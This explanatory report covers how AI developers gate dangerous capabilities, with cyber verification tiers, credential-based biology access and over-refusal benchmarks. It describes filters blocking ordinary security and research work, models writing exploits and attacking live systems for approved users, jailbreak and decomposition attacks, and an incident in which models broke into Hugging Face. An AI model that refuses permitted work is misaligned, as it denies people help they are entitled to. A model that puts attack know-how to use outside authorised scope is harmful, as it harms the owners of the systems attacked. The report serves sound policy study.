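# Access policies for AI capabilities: who decides what a deployer of a fine-tuned model may use

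## What is an access policy for a model's capabilities?

An access policy for an AI model is a rule for who may use which of the model's capabilities, and on what conditions. A capability is the ability to do a particular kind of task, such as finding flaws in software or working out a drug dose. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this informal sense and calls a collection of capabilities a capability profile. Many models refuse the same requests from everybody, but developers increasingly restrict individual capabilities to customers who meet stated conditions. Through an application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI offers vetted businesses and security practitioners its most capable models for security work that could serve attack as well as defence.

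Such a policy usually involves three parties. The developer trains the model and first releases or serves it. The deployer uses the model in a product or workflow, often after adapting it, and the user interacts with what the deployer offers. If a hospital builds a note-taking assistant on a purchased model, the hospital is the deployer and its doctors are the users. The EU's AI Act defines these roles slightly differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops a system or model and puts it on the market, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. A company that builds somebody else's model into a product and sells it can therefore be a provider under the Act, although in ordinary speech it is a deployer.

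A developer can keep or hand over a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, while others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, such as a hospital's discharge letters. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Operators can attach or detach adapters, so many customers can share one underlying model. A classifier is a separate model that sorts requests or answers and blocks those of a given kind.

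### How computer security handles access

Computer scientists developed most of the methods for such rules long before language models. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) describe their modern form in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a handbook for US federal agencies. A subject (a person or a program) asks to perform an operation on an object, such as a file. Both the subject and the object have attributes, such as the subject's job title and department. A policy specifies which attributes each must have for the operation to be allowed. In the handbook's example, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. The decision can also depend on conditions such as the time of day or the current threat level.

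Older systems kept a list of names for each file, or gave each person a role with fixed permissions. A rule based on attributes has an advantage over both because its author does not need to know in advance who will request access. When cardiology hires another nurse practitioner, nobody has to edit the rule. This suits an AI developer, who cannot list every clinic that may one day want to use a model.

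Hu and colleagues also separate the part of a system that makes the decision from the part that carries it out. The policy decision point applies the rule to the attributes and returns permit or deny. The policy enforcement point then opens the file or keeps it shut. The two can run on different machines under different management, and the attributes often come from other sources, such as a personnel office for names and a security office for clearances. With an AI model, three different organisations may well vouch for a doctor's licence, write the rule and run the computer, and this division causes much of the trouble.

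Three design principles from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, are directly relevant to models. Denial by default, which they call "fail-safe defaults", means that nobody has access until a rule grants it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse a legitimate user, who complains, while a faulty mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error.

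(Readers who come from computer security should beware of one word. For Saltzer and Schroeder a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. In the AI literature it is nearly the opposite, the thing to which the ticket would admit you.)

Least privilege has already spread to AI governance, mainly for agents, which are AI systems that plan and act on their own. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a synthesis by an international group of researchers, lists it among the clearest areas of emerging agreement on managing the risks of agents. Its version is stricter than the classical one because an agent's permissions should fit the current task and change as the task does. According to the same document, no regulator can yet enforce this as law.

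The object is harder to carry over because a capability, unlike a medical record, is not a separate, labeled file. An ordinary model uses the same weights to help a student with cell biology and to help someone with a worse purpose. Before any decision point can apply a rule, something has to judge which capability a request calls on, usually from the text alone.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

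OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to repair a product might write this, but so might someone who has stolen a copy of it. This is the dual-use dilemma, in which the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why.

Suppose 1,000 people send the identical sentence and ten of them mean harm. A filter that works from the sentence alone has to treat them all alike. Refusing denies help to 990 honest people, while answering also helps the ten who mean harm. Refusing at random reduces one error only by increasing the other. A more capable filter would do no better here, because the missing information is about the sender and isn't in the sentence.

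Real requests do differ in their wording, so the observed error may not all be of this irreducible kind. Two benchmarks from 2026 give partial evidence for biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 leading models on the same 141 research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The strictest models were not the best at separating the risk levels. Grok 4.20 was the best, scoring 0.787 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Some of the error is therefore bad judgement, which better models can reduce.

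*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the agent software around it on 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard in the attached data. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across systems, and those that caught more hazards did so largely by refusing more of everything. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to surface wording, since most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model had considered the task. The test is hard on such filters because its makers hid the hazards where a keyword would not find them. When GPT-5.5 and Grok could reason about whether a task was safe, they correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous ones, up from 13%,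 though the sample was small.

Interpreting requests more accurately will probably narrow these ranges, but a filter still will not be able to verify who is asking, because anyone can type "I am a virologist" in the chat.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the idea of controlling who uses a model, as an alternative to publishing or withholding it. The debate at the time was about which models, code and papers AI researchers should share. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and that a developer can offer the tool without giving away the information. The paper compares such access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the early example. Approved customers used it over the internet while the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI sorted uses into allowed,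 forbidden and case-by-case.

Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information is a poor substitute for an access policy, because no amount of know-how is enough for good uses but too little for bad ones. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found replacement code online and had the complete chatbot.

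Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may do what with the system. Some are built into the software, and others are part of the procedure for getting access. A developer who does not want a model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from its training data, or vet customers and reject those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification controls stop people from undoing the use controls, for example by retraining the model to learn what the developer left out. Shevlane calls maintaining both kinds on a customer's own machine "an uphill struggle". It is far easier when the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use, change the rules and withdraw a capability that causes problems.

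### Wybitul's framework

Structured access left open how a system would handle each request in the grey zone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed an answer, but the design has not been implemented.

The developer starts by defining content categories with the help of experts in the field. Each category is a group of sensitive topics with a risk rating. Biology already has official safety levels, but they mostly rate whole organisms, so the experts would have to divide the subject into smaller pieces of knowledge and estimate how often each is used for harmless and harmful purposes.

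Each category then gets a credential. In Wybitul's example, anyone may ask about basic biology, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate. The identity check would have a one-time cost of under two dollars per user. It would mostly deter misuse and create an audit trail, since a passport doesn't show what its holder intends, so the certificate has to provide more assurance.

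While the model writes its answer, the system classifies the text into one of the categories. Wybitul considers three ways of doing this. Separate models for separate customers would be the most robust option, but far too expensive. Specialised modules inside one model might work, but they existed only in theory when Wybitul wrote. Ordinary classifiers are ready now, but they are often weaker than the model they supervise, which an attacker can exploit.

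Finally, the system compares the category with the user's credentials and chooses a response based partly on the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is confident and the credential is missing, the system refuses and names the check that would unlock the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system might let the model write the answer but log the exchange more closely and review the text before the user gets it. Grey-zone material is off by default, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder. This also makes decomposition attacks harder, in which people split one forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones, because those questions now need a credential too.

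The effect of verification on honest users depends on which error the developer wants to fix. Offering it where the system already refuses can only help them, since they can either accept the refusal as before or prove who they are, but adding a check where the system currently answers is a burden. As an upper bound on that burden, Wybitul estimates that a very crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, or 2.98% if it covered all of biology. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an existing safety filter, wrongly refuse about 0.5% of queries, so the burden of the pathogen rule looks tolerable.

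The figure comes from a keyword search over topic labels for a million conversations on the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. A biotechnology company that sends requests from its own software would not appear there, though the rule would matter most for that kind of deployer. The figure is also an average over all users, so a rule that affects fewer than one query in a hundred may still hinder a microbiologist throughout the working day.

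Wybitul concedes two further drawbacks. A system that ties real identities to questions enables surveillance, and its records can leak. Certificates available only in some countries also shut out competent researchers who live elsewhere. The proposed remedies are privacy-preserving logs and manual approval for those researchers. Manual approval would bring back some of the case-by-case judgement that the certificates were meant to replace.

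### One request, followed through

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. A developer offers three restricted capabilities to three deployers, each with different attributes.

| Restricted capability | Hospital: state licence, clinicians log in by name | Security firm: verified company, written permission from the owners of the systems it tests | Tutoring app: verified company, most users under 18 |
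|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a drug dose for a patient | Yes, for clinicians | No | No |
| Finding exploitable flaws in software | No | Yes, for systems it has permission to test | No |
| Detailed laboratory methods for pathogens | Only for laboratory staff with a biosafety certificate | No | No |

Each column is a capability profile. The hospital is perhaps the most respectable of the three, but it still gets a "no" for software flaws because treating patients does not require that capability. If its IT department wants to test the hospital's own systems, it can apply and show a different attribute. The tutoring app's column depends heavily on age, which is subject to its own laws.

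An engineer at the security firm asks the model to find vulnerabilities in a program. Months earlier, the firm applied for access and supplied identification and a description of its professional use, the two things OpenAI's form requests. The developer recorded the result on the firm's account. The request arrives with the account's digital key, which identifies the deployer. A classifier labels the request as a search for software flaws. The decision point looks up the rule for that capability, finds the required attribute on the account and returns "permit". The enforcement point passes the request to a version of the model that refuses less often and logs the exchange. If the same request had come from the tutoring app, the decision point would have found no rule permitting it, and the pupil would have got a refusal or a general lesson on writing safe code.

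The developer knows the firm's account but not the engineer, so it has to rely on the firm to control who uses the key. The developer also can't easily tell whether the program belongs to a client who gave permission. The table requires this permission, but no component in the chain can check it.

### Contract, service and weights

Partly because of that gap, a policy can be set out in more than one place, including a contract. Approved Daybreak customers have to accept a Cyber Abuse Policy and, according to an OpenAI help page, are themselves responsible for staying within the approved scope. A contract can cover facts that no classifier can establish, such as who owns the code, and it can still bind a customer who runs the model elsewhere. But it works mostly after a breach, and only if somebody notices.

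The second place is the service around the model, which includes the accounts, classifiers, logs and switches on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Daybreak uses this too, since customers have to explicitly turn on reduced refusals for some models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI vendors document, lists permissions per project and per role at Google and OpenAI, as well as Google's restrictions on which models an organisation may access. These controls mostly apply to accounts, projects and whole models, so they are coarser than a rule about one capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes scaling such measures with the power of the model, from broad availability for less powerful models to registration, identity checks and monitoring for more powerful ones. The operator can change the service's rules overnight, but the service controls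 only the requests that pass through it, so complete mediation ends once someone downloads the weights.

Finally, a policy can be built into the weights themselves. Roland and colleagues train a model with modules that an operator can remove, one for each sensitive field, and *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes published weights in which some capabilities stay locked without a secret key. Such a policy would remain in every copy of the file. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is still bound by the licence it accepted, and the model keeps whatever limits the developer managed to train into it. But the hospital controls the classifiers and logs, and can switch them off.

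## How do AI companies choose who gets restricted capabilities?

The two largest verification programmes, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, are both in cybersecurity. Each company checks applicants, assigns those it approves to a tier and relaxes its safeguards according to that tier. Both programmes are forms of structured access, since customers reach the models through the companies' own services or through cloud partners. OpenAI trains separate models for advanced security work, while Anthropic gives approved customers the same underlying model that the public uses, with lighter filters.

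### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI released its first security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April 2026 through Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme it now calls Daybreak. By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with two requests.

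The first request is for an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) for a published flaw in the web toolkit React. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and suggested a scanner for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. The second request is to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it and reported system details from the test machine it had broken into.

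OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was also meant to be more skilled. OpenAI trained this version of its general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol to find zero-days (flaws not yet known to the software's makers) and to chain several exploits into one attack. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, August 2026) introduced the model and created the current access tiers. Daybreak Blue lifts the filters around general-purpose models for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised Cyber models.

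The newest of these is GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) identifies its base as GPT-6 Astra. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), it wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities in OpenAI's tests, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software. OpenAI rates its cyber capability "Critical", one step above GPT-5.6-Cyber's rating, and released it first to a select group of Red customers.

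OpenAI now gates its models as follows:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with a further approval |

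Blue approval therefore does not change how the newest general models handle security requests. A Blue customer whose requests GPT-6.2 Astra keeps refusing has to use an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol, or belong to an organisation that can qualify for Red. OpenAI says it is working on extending the lighter treatment of Astra to Blue customers.

### Getting into Daybreak and switching it on

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that confirms a sign-in. OpenAI then disables passwords and email codes on the account, so someone who tricks the owner into revealing a password cannot sign in with it. Existing members had to meet these requirements by 1 October 2026, a month later than OpenAI first announced.

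Organisations can apply for either tier through a separate process. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security work, its intended use and the workspace where it will use the models. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem, and warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. After admitting an organisation, OpenAI relies on monitoring, limits on approved use and formal legal declarations by the customer.

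Daybreak is off by default, even after OpenAI approves access. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the workspace owner switches it on for particular roles or groups. For software that calls the models directly, an administrator enables it for a named project other than the organisation's default. Each request can then specify Blue, Red or standard treatment. In the Codex app, users make the same choice with a toggle.

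A bank with Red approval, for example, can enable Daybreak for the project used by its penetration testers, who try to break into the bank's systems with its permission, and leave it off for its customer chatbot's project. The testers' routine requests can also run under standard safeguards. On earlier models, a request that didn't specify a tier got the highest one available. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such a request gets standard safeguards, which is closer to the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

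OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists fine-tuning as unsupported, so customers cannot train the Red model further. A security firm can give the model tools and instructions, but only OpenAI can change its weights.

### What the 95% completion rate measures

OpenAI created an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, to show how much less often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses requests. The test consists of requests for advanced and often offensive work, such as bypassing a login check, gaining higher privileges on a machine or developing a chain of exploits. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests and GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue.

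OpenAI does not say how many prompts it used, how it selected them or what counted as completing one. If there were 1,000, the difference between Sol's two scores would be five answers. The jump to 95.0% is far too large to come from rounding, but the test measures willingness on requests chosen to be sensitive, so a model that agreed to everything would score 100%. The announcement has no matching figure for requests that even a Red customer should not get help with, so the result cannot show whether the model distinguishes them from legitimate work.

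Blue's 2.0% score shows that Sol has two layers of protection. Blue lifts the outer filters, but the model itself still declines almost every time on these prompts, and OpenAI had to train it further to change that. The score doesn't measure how useful Blue is for its intended jobs, such as incident response and malware analysis, because the test covers the work that Red is for.

One published prompt is a request for a Mac tool that gets around the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. The prompt does not specify whose computer the tool is for, so any justification for helping has to come from the account's approved status.

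The completion rate is also a poor measure of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and on an internal test of finding new flaws. It did worse at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, under the standard limit of 300 turns. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that the new model did best on every task, but OpenAI's results contradict this.

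### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic began by withholding a general model from the public. In April 2026, it gave selected companies access to the unreleased Claude Mythos so that they could prepare their defences, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. The programme, Project Glasswing, started with about 50 organisations and later expanded to roughly 200, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*.

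Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse, and that, as far as it knew, nobody had developed them. Its first attempt at a wider release was Claude Fable 5. Anthropic states that Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 share their underlying models with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Each pair is therefore one model under two access policies, with additional safeguards on Fable, especially for cybersecurity and biology.

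Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that at launch, when the safeguards caught a sensitive request to Fable 5, the service could block it and pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, but the share may be much higher for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the conservative filters on its public models block most cyber work, although programmers can still use those models to review code or fix a known flaw.

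### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older programme that had given vetted teams lighter safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. All three tiers of the new programme include Mythos, and the tier determines which kinds of work the safeguards allow. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets them out:

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users |
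|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations with an offensive security team | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, after a review together with the US government | Up to 25 |

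In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a service with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester who asks about a dangerous virus is subject to the same biology filters as everyone else.

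Individuals who apply for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. Red Team applicants must also provide evidence of that work. An established testing firm can use a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent redacted report, contract document or client reference. Anthropic doesn't promise to approve a firm that has all of these.

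As with Daybreak, an administrator then has to assign the access, by role on Enterprise plans and by workspace for customers who call the models from their own software. For small companies on a Team plan, access applies to every user. An accountant therefore gets the same lighter safeguards as a security engineer, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege.

The programme requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. This matters to security teams because their prompts may describe unfixed flaws. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses had objected to an earlier retention rule for Anthropic's strongest models, and that the company backed away from it in September. Organisations with an exemption for those models can now use the verification programme internally without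 retention. Anthropic also plans a system that would keep the records in cloud storage the customer controls.

Daybreak approval doesn't include an exemption from data retention, which OpenAI handles separately. If a project that uses GPT-6 Cyber has an exemption, OpenAI requires a feature called Private Safety Processing.

### Deployers with customers of their own

By default, both programmes forbid a security company from building a restricted model into something it sells, since that would extend the company's approval to people the developer has not checked. OpenAI directs companies that want to do this to a separate partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among those allowed to use the models in products and client work.

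Anthropic distinguishes such products by how much control the customer gets. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a finished patch or an alert has much less opportunity to do so. For example, Anthropic's Claude Security scanner runs Mythos over a customer's code and returns findings with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

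An approved security firm can apply to sell a managed service, in which its staff run the model and clients see only reviewed results. It can also apply to sell a "constrained" defensive product that clients use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. Each offering needs its own approval. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model. These rules are fairly strict for deployers, but they let Anthropic allow useful results to reach clients without having to verify everyone who receives them.

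### A separate model or lighter filters?

The contrast between the companies is not perfectly clean, since Daybreak Blue also consists of lighter filters over a general model. Red is where OpenAI's approach differs. The separate model lets OpenAI keep strong refusals in the version it sells to the public. If an attacker got past the filters around Sol, the 2.0% result suggests that the model would still refuse most of these requests when asked plainly. (A clever prompt might overcome the refusals too, which the test does not measure.)

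That protection requires a second model, which OpenAI has to train, evaluate and eventually replace. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for example, will leave OpenAI's programming interface in February 2027, and its users have to move to another model. Specialisation can also make some work worse, as the shorter vulnerability reports show. The customer may pay more as well. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* lists a price of $20 per million tokens of input and $100 per million of output, well above the general GPT-6 models. (A token is a word or part of one.)

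Anthropic can offer a new model to approved customers by using lighter filters, without training a special version. It can also change a filter without changing the model for everyone. Mythos 5.2 is already available in every tier, so an independent researcher with Defense Access can use it for defensive work with fewer blocks. The equivalent OpenAI customer, an individual with Blue, gets GPT-6.2 Astra only with standard safeguards.

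The disadvantage is that more depends on the filters, because Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos. If its extra safeguards fail, a member of the public may reach capabilities that Anthropic meant to restrict. Forrester reports that Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards across the board). Strict filters inconvenience everyone without approval, and approved customers may still encounter blocks from both the filters and the model itself.

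According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company addressed another weakness of permissive models by training GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. This should help keep an agent working on one server from moving into another outside that scope, but it does not help when the researcher gives a false scope.

### Stolen and lent accounts

Someone who steals an account can use the model but doesn't get its weights, and the developer can cut off access once it notices the theft, but the thief keeps any exploits already written. What else the thief can do depends on the account's tier. With Red access, a thief could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95% of the sensitive requests in OpenAI's test. With Blue access, the thief would get a general model with fewer filters, which is useful for finding flaws but tends to refuse to carry out attacks. Anthropic's tiers limit the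 damage similarly, since a stolen Defense account should not allow the exploit development permitted to a red team.

Both companies therefore put much of their effort into protecting accounts. A physical key makes an account harder to steal remotely. An account's digital keys are less secure because anyone who copies one can use it to send requests. Anthropic requires digital keys used for Defense Access to expire within seven days and will ban them from 15 December 2026. It already requires them to be turned off in the higher tiers. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI checks that requests come from an approved internet address.

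Lending is harder to prevent, since an approved person can hand over the physical key or type in somebody else's request. Anthropic's higher tiers discourage lending with background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on the number of users. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. These measures tie the account more closely to the organisation that passed the check, but they cannot detect that a legitimate tester is working for the wrong client, so AI companies still need monitoring to catch misuse by people who sign in correctly.

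In Infosecurity Magazine, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio welcomed the two Daybreak tiers but argued that the important controls are those in the customer's own infrastructure that limit what the agent can reach and let the customer see what it is doing. OpenAI similarly advises Daybreak customers to use isolated test environments without access to sensitive systems or the open internet.

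### Complaints from defenders

The filters have frustrated people doing ordinary security work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about patterns in new settings for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a developer saves or shares code. The service blocked the question as a usage policy violation and referred Helton to the verification programme. Axios reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models.

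Delays in approval matter most during an attack. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and according to Goller the responders there could not use frontier models during the incident. He thought Daybreak Blue would solve this problem, but it would do so only for teams that already had approval or could get it quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

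The companies respond to these complaints mainly by widening access for people they can verify. OpenAI expects to admit more customers as its checks on identity, scope and misuse improve. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false alarms for secure coding. Some evidence also suggests that access helps defenders. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The number does not show how many they repaired, or how many they would have found without Mythos.

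Verification can also go wrong. In August, OpenAI told applicants on a help page that they could not retry or appeal a failed verification, and that support staff could neither overturn the result nor explain it further. On the same page, OpenAI apologised to some individuals who had lost Blue access because of a fault in its verification process, and invited them to apply again without guaranteeing that they would regain access. Anthropic, by contrast, lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and gives those who qualify for a lower tier access to it while the company reviews the rest of their application.

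Anthropic still reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary, calls the company an arbiter of "responsible" cyber research and describes this role as unavoidable but "a lot of discretion". The concern is reasonable, because a rejected penetration tester may have every client's permission and still be unable to use a tool that competitors have.

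Published criteria reduce that discretion somewhat, because applicants can see what evidence to bring. But some criteria require judgement. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that the company considered an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share access. Anthropic also took a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. By December, it had removed this explanation from the article and added a list of the documents that a government red team should submit.

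## Can a licence or an affiliation show that a deployer may be trusted?

OpenAI and Anthropic gather their own evidence about the security firms that apply to them, such as business registrations and client references. In biology and medicine, other institutions have vetted people for much longer. Universities check the people they hire and states license doctors, so a developer can rely on their judgement instead of forming its own.

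Credentials prove different things depending on who issues them. A passport establishes who somebody is. A medical licence also shows that its holder completed the training, and it makes the holder accountable because the board that granted it can revoke it. A university post gives the developer an employer to contact if something goes wrong. None of these credentials proves what the holder intends to do. The US Justice Department concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence institute who died before any trial. Ivins would have passed almost any check of identity, employer or publications.

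Credentials are indirect evidence of intent. Someone with a career to lose has more reason to behave, and someone who only wants to do harm will seldom spend ten years qualifying. Checking credentials cannot identify malicious users, but it can make them rarer, though how much rarer is mostly guesswork.

### Stricter checks for riskier tools

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a scheme for checking applicants who want to use models trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats. The check depends on the tool's risk level and on whether the applicant wants to download the whole model or send requests through an API (an interface for other software) to a copy on the host's servers.

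| Risk level and example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low: predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low: general model of protein or gene sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium: designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
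| 4, high: trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Above the lowest level, the required check is one step lower if the model stays on the host's server. The host can then watch for unusual requests and keep the safeguards in place, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded copy. For levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello want a licence that forbids further sharing, and they suggest a signature instead of a click to accept it.

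The checks are fairly ordinary. A biologist who wants to use the gene-therapy model online needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. A university email address could show that link. To download the model, the biologist must also give a reason and prove their identity more firmly, for example with government ID or in a video call. The host looks for signs that the biologist belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or a record in ORCID, a public register of researchers. Before a level 4 download, the host checks the project itself, perhaps by reading grant documents or calling a colleague who knows the plans.

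Calling an applicant's colleague probably comes closest to testing intent, because it compares the applicant's account with someone else's. But the call covers only the declared project, and an applicant with a genuine grant for vaccine research could still use the model for something else.

Companies that make DNA to order go further, often asking for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer when an order resembles a pathogen's DNA. The difference seems reasonable, since a model produces only a design, which somebody still has to make in a laboratory. It is less reasonable for a model that controls laboratory robots, and Carter and Butchello say such tools may need additional oversight.

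The risk level is the weak point because developers mostly have to assign it themselves. Carter and Butchello list factors that should raise it, including new experimental data and the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, but they acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise or money for a full assessment. Even simple registration can lapse at a laboratory with high staff turnover, so they recommend shared platforms that would host tools and vet users for many developers.

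### Letting the university vouch

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that a researcher's employer do most of the vetting. The model is banking, where anti-money-laundering rules require banks to verify customers, refuse those on sanctions lists and watch for suspicious transactions. The paper argues that biology needs something similar because judging content works badly in that field. Screening software can compare a protein design with known pathogens, but a new design may resemble none of them, and no current method reliably predicts from a sequence whether the protein would be harmful.

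Under one scheme, researchers apply through their home institution, which confirms their identity and role, vouches for the intended use and accepts responsibility for the vetting. The model's host keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this. It might require little of an institution for access to a small protein model, but accept only institutions with proven oversight for a model that designs whole genomes. The host also refuses anyone who is on certain US government lists or has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

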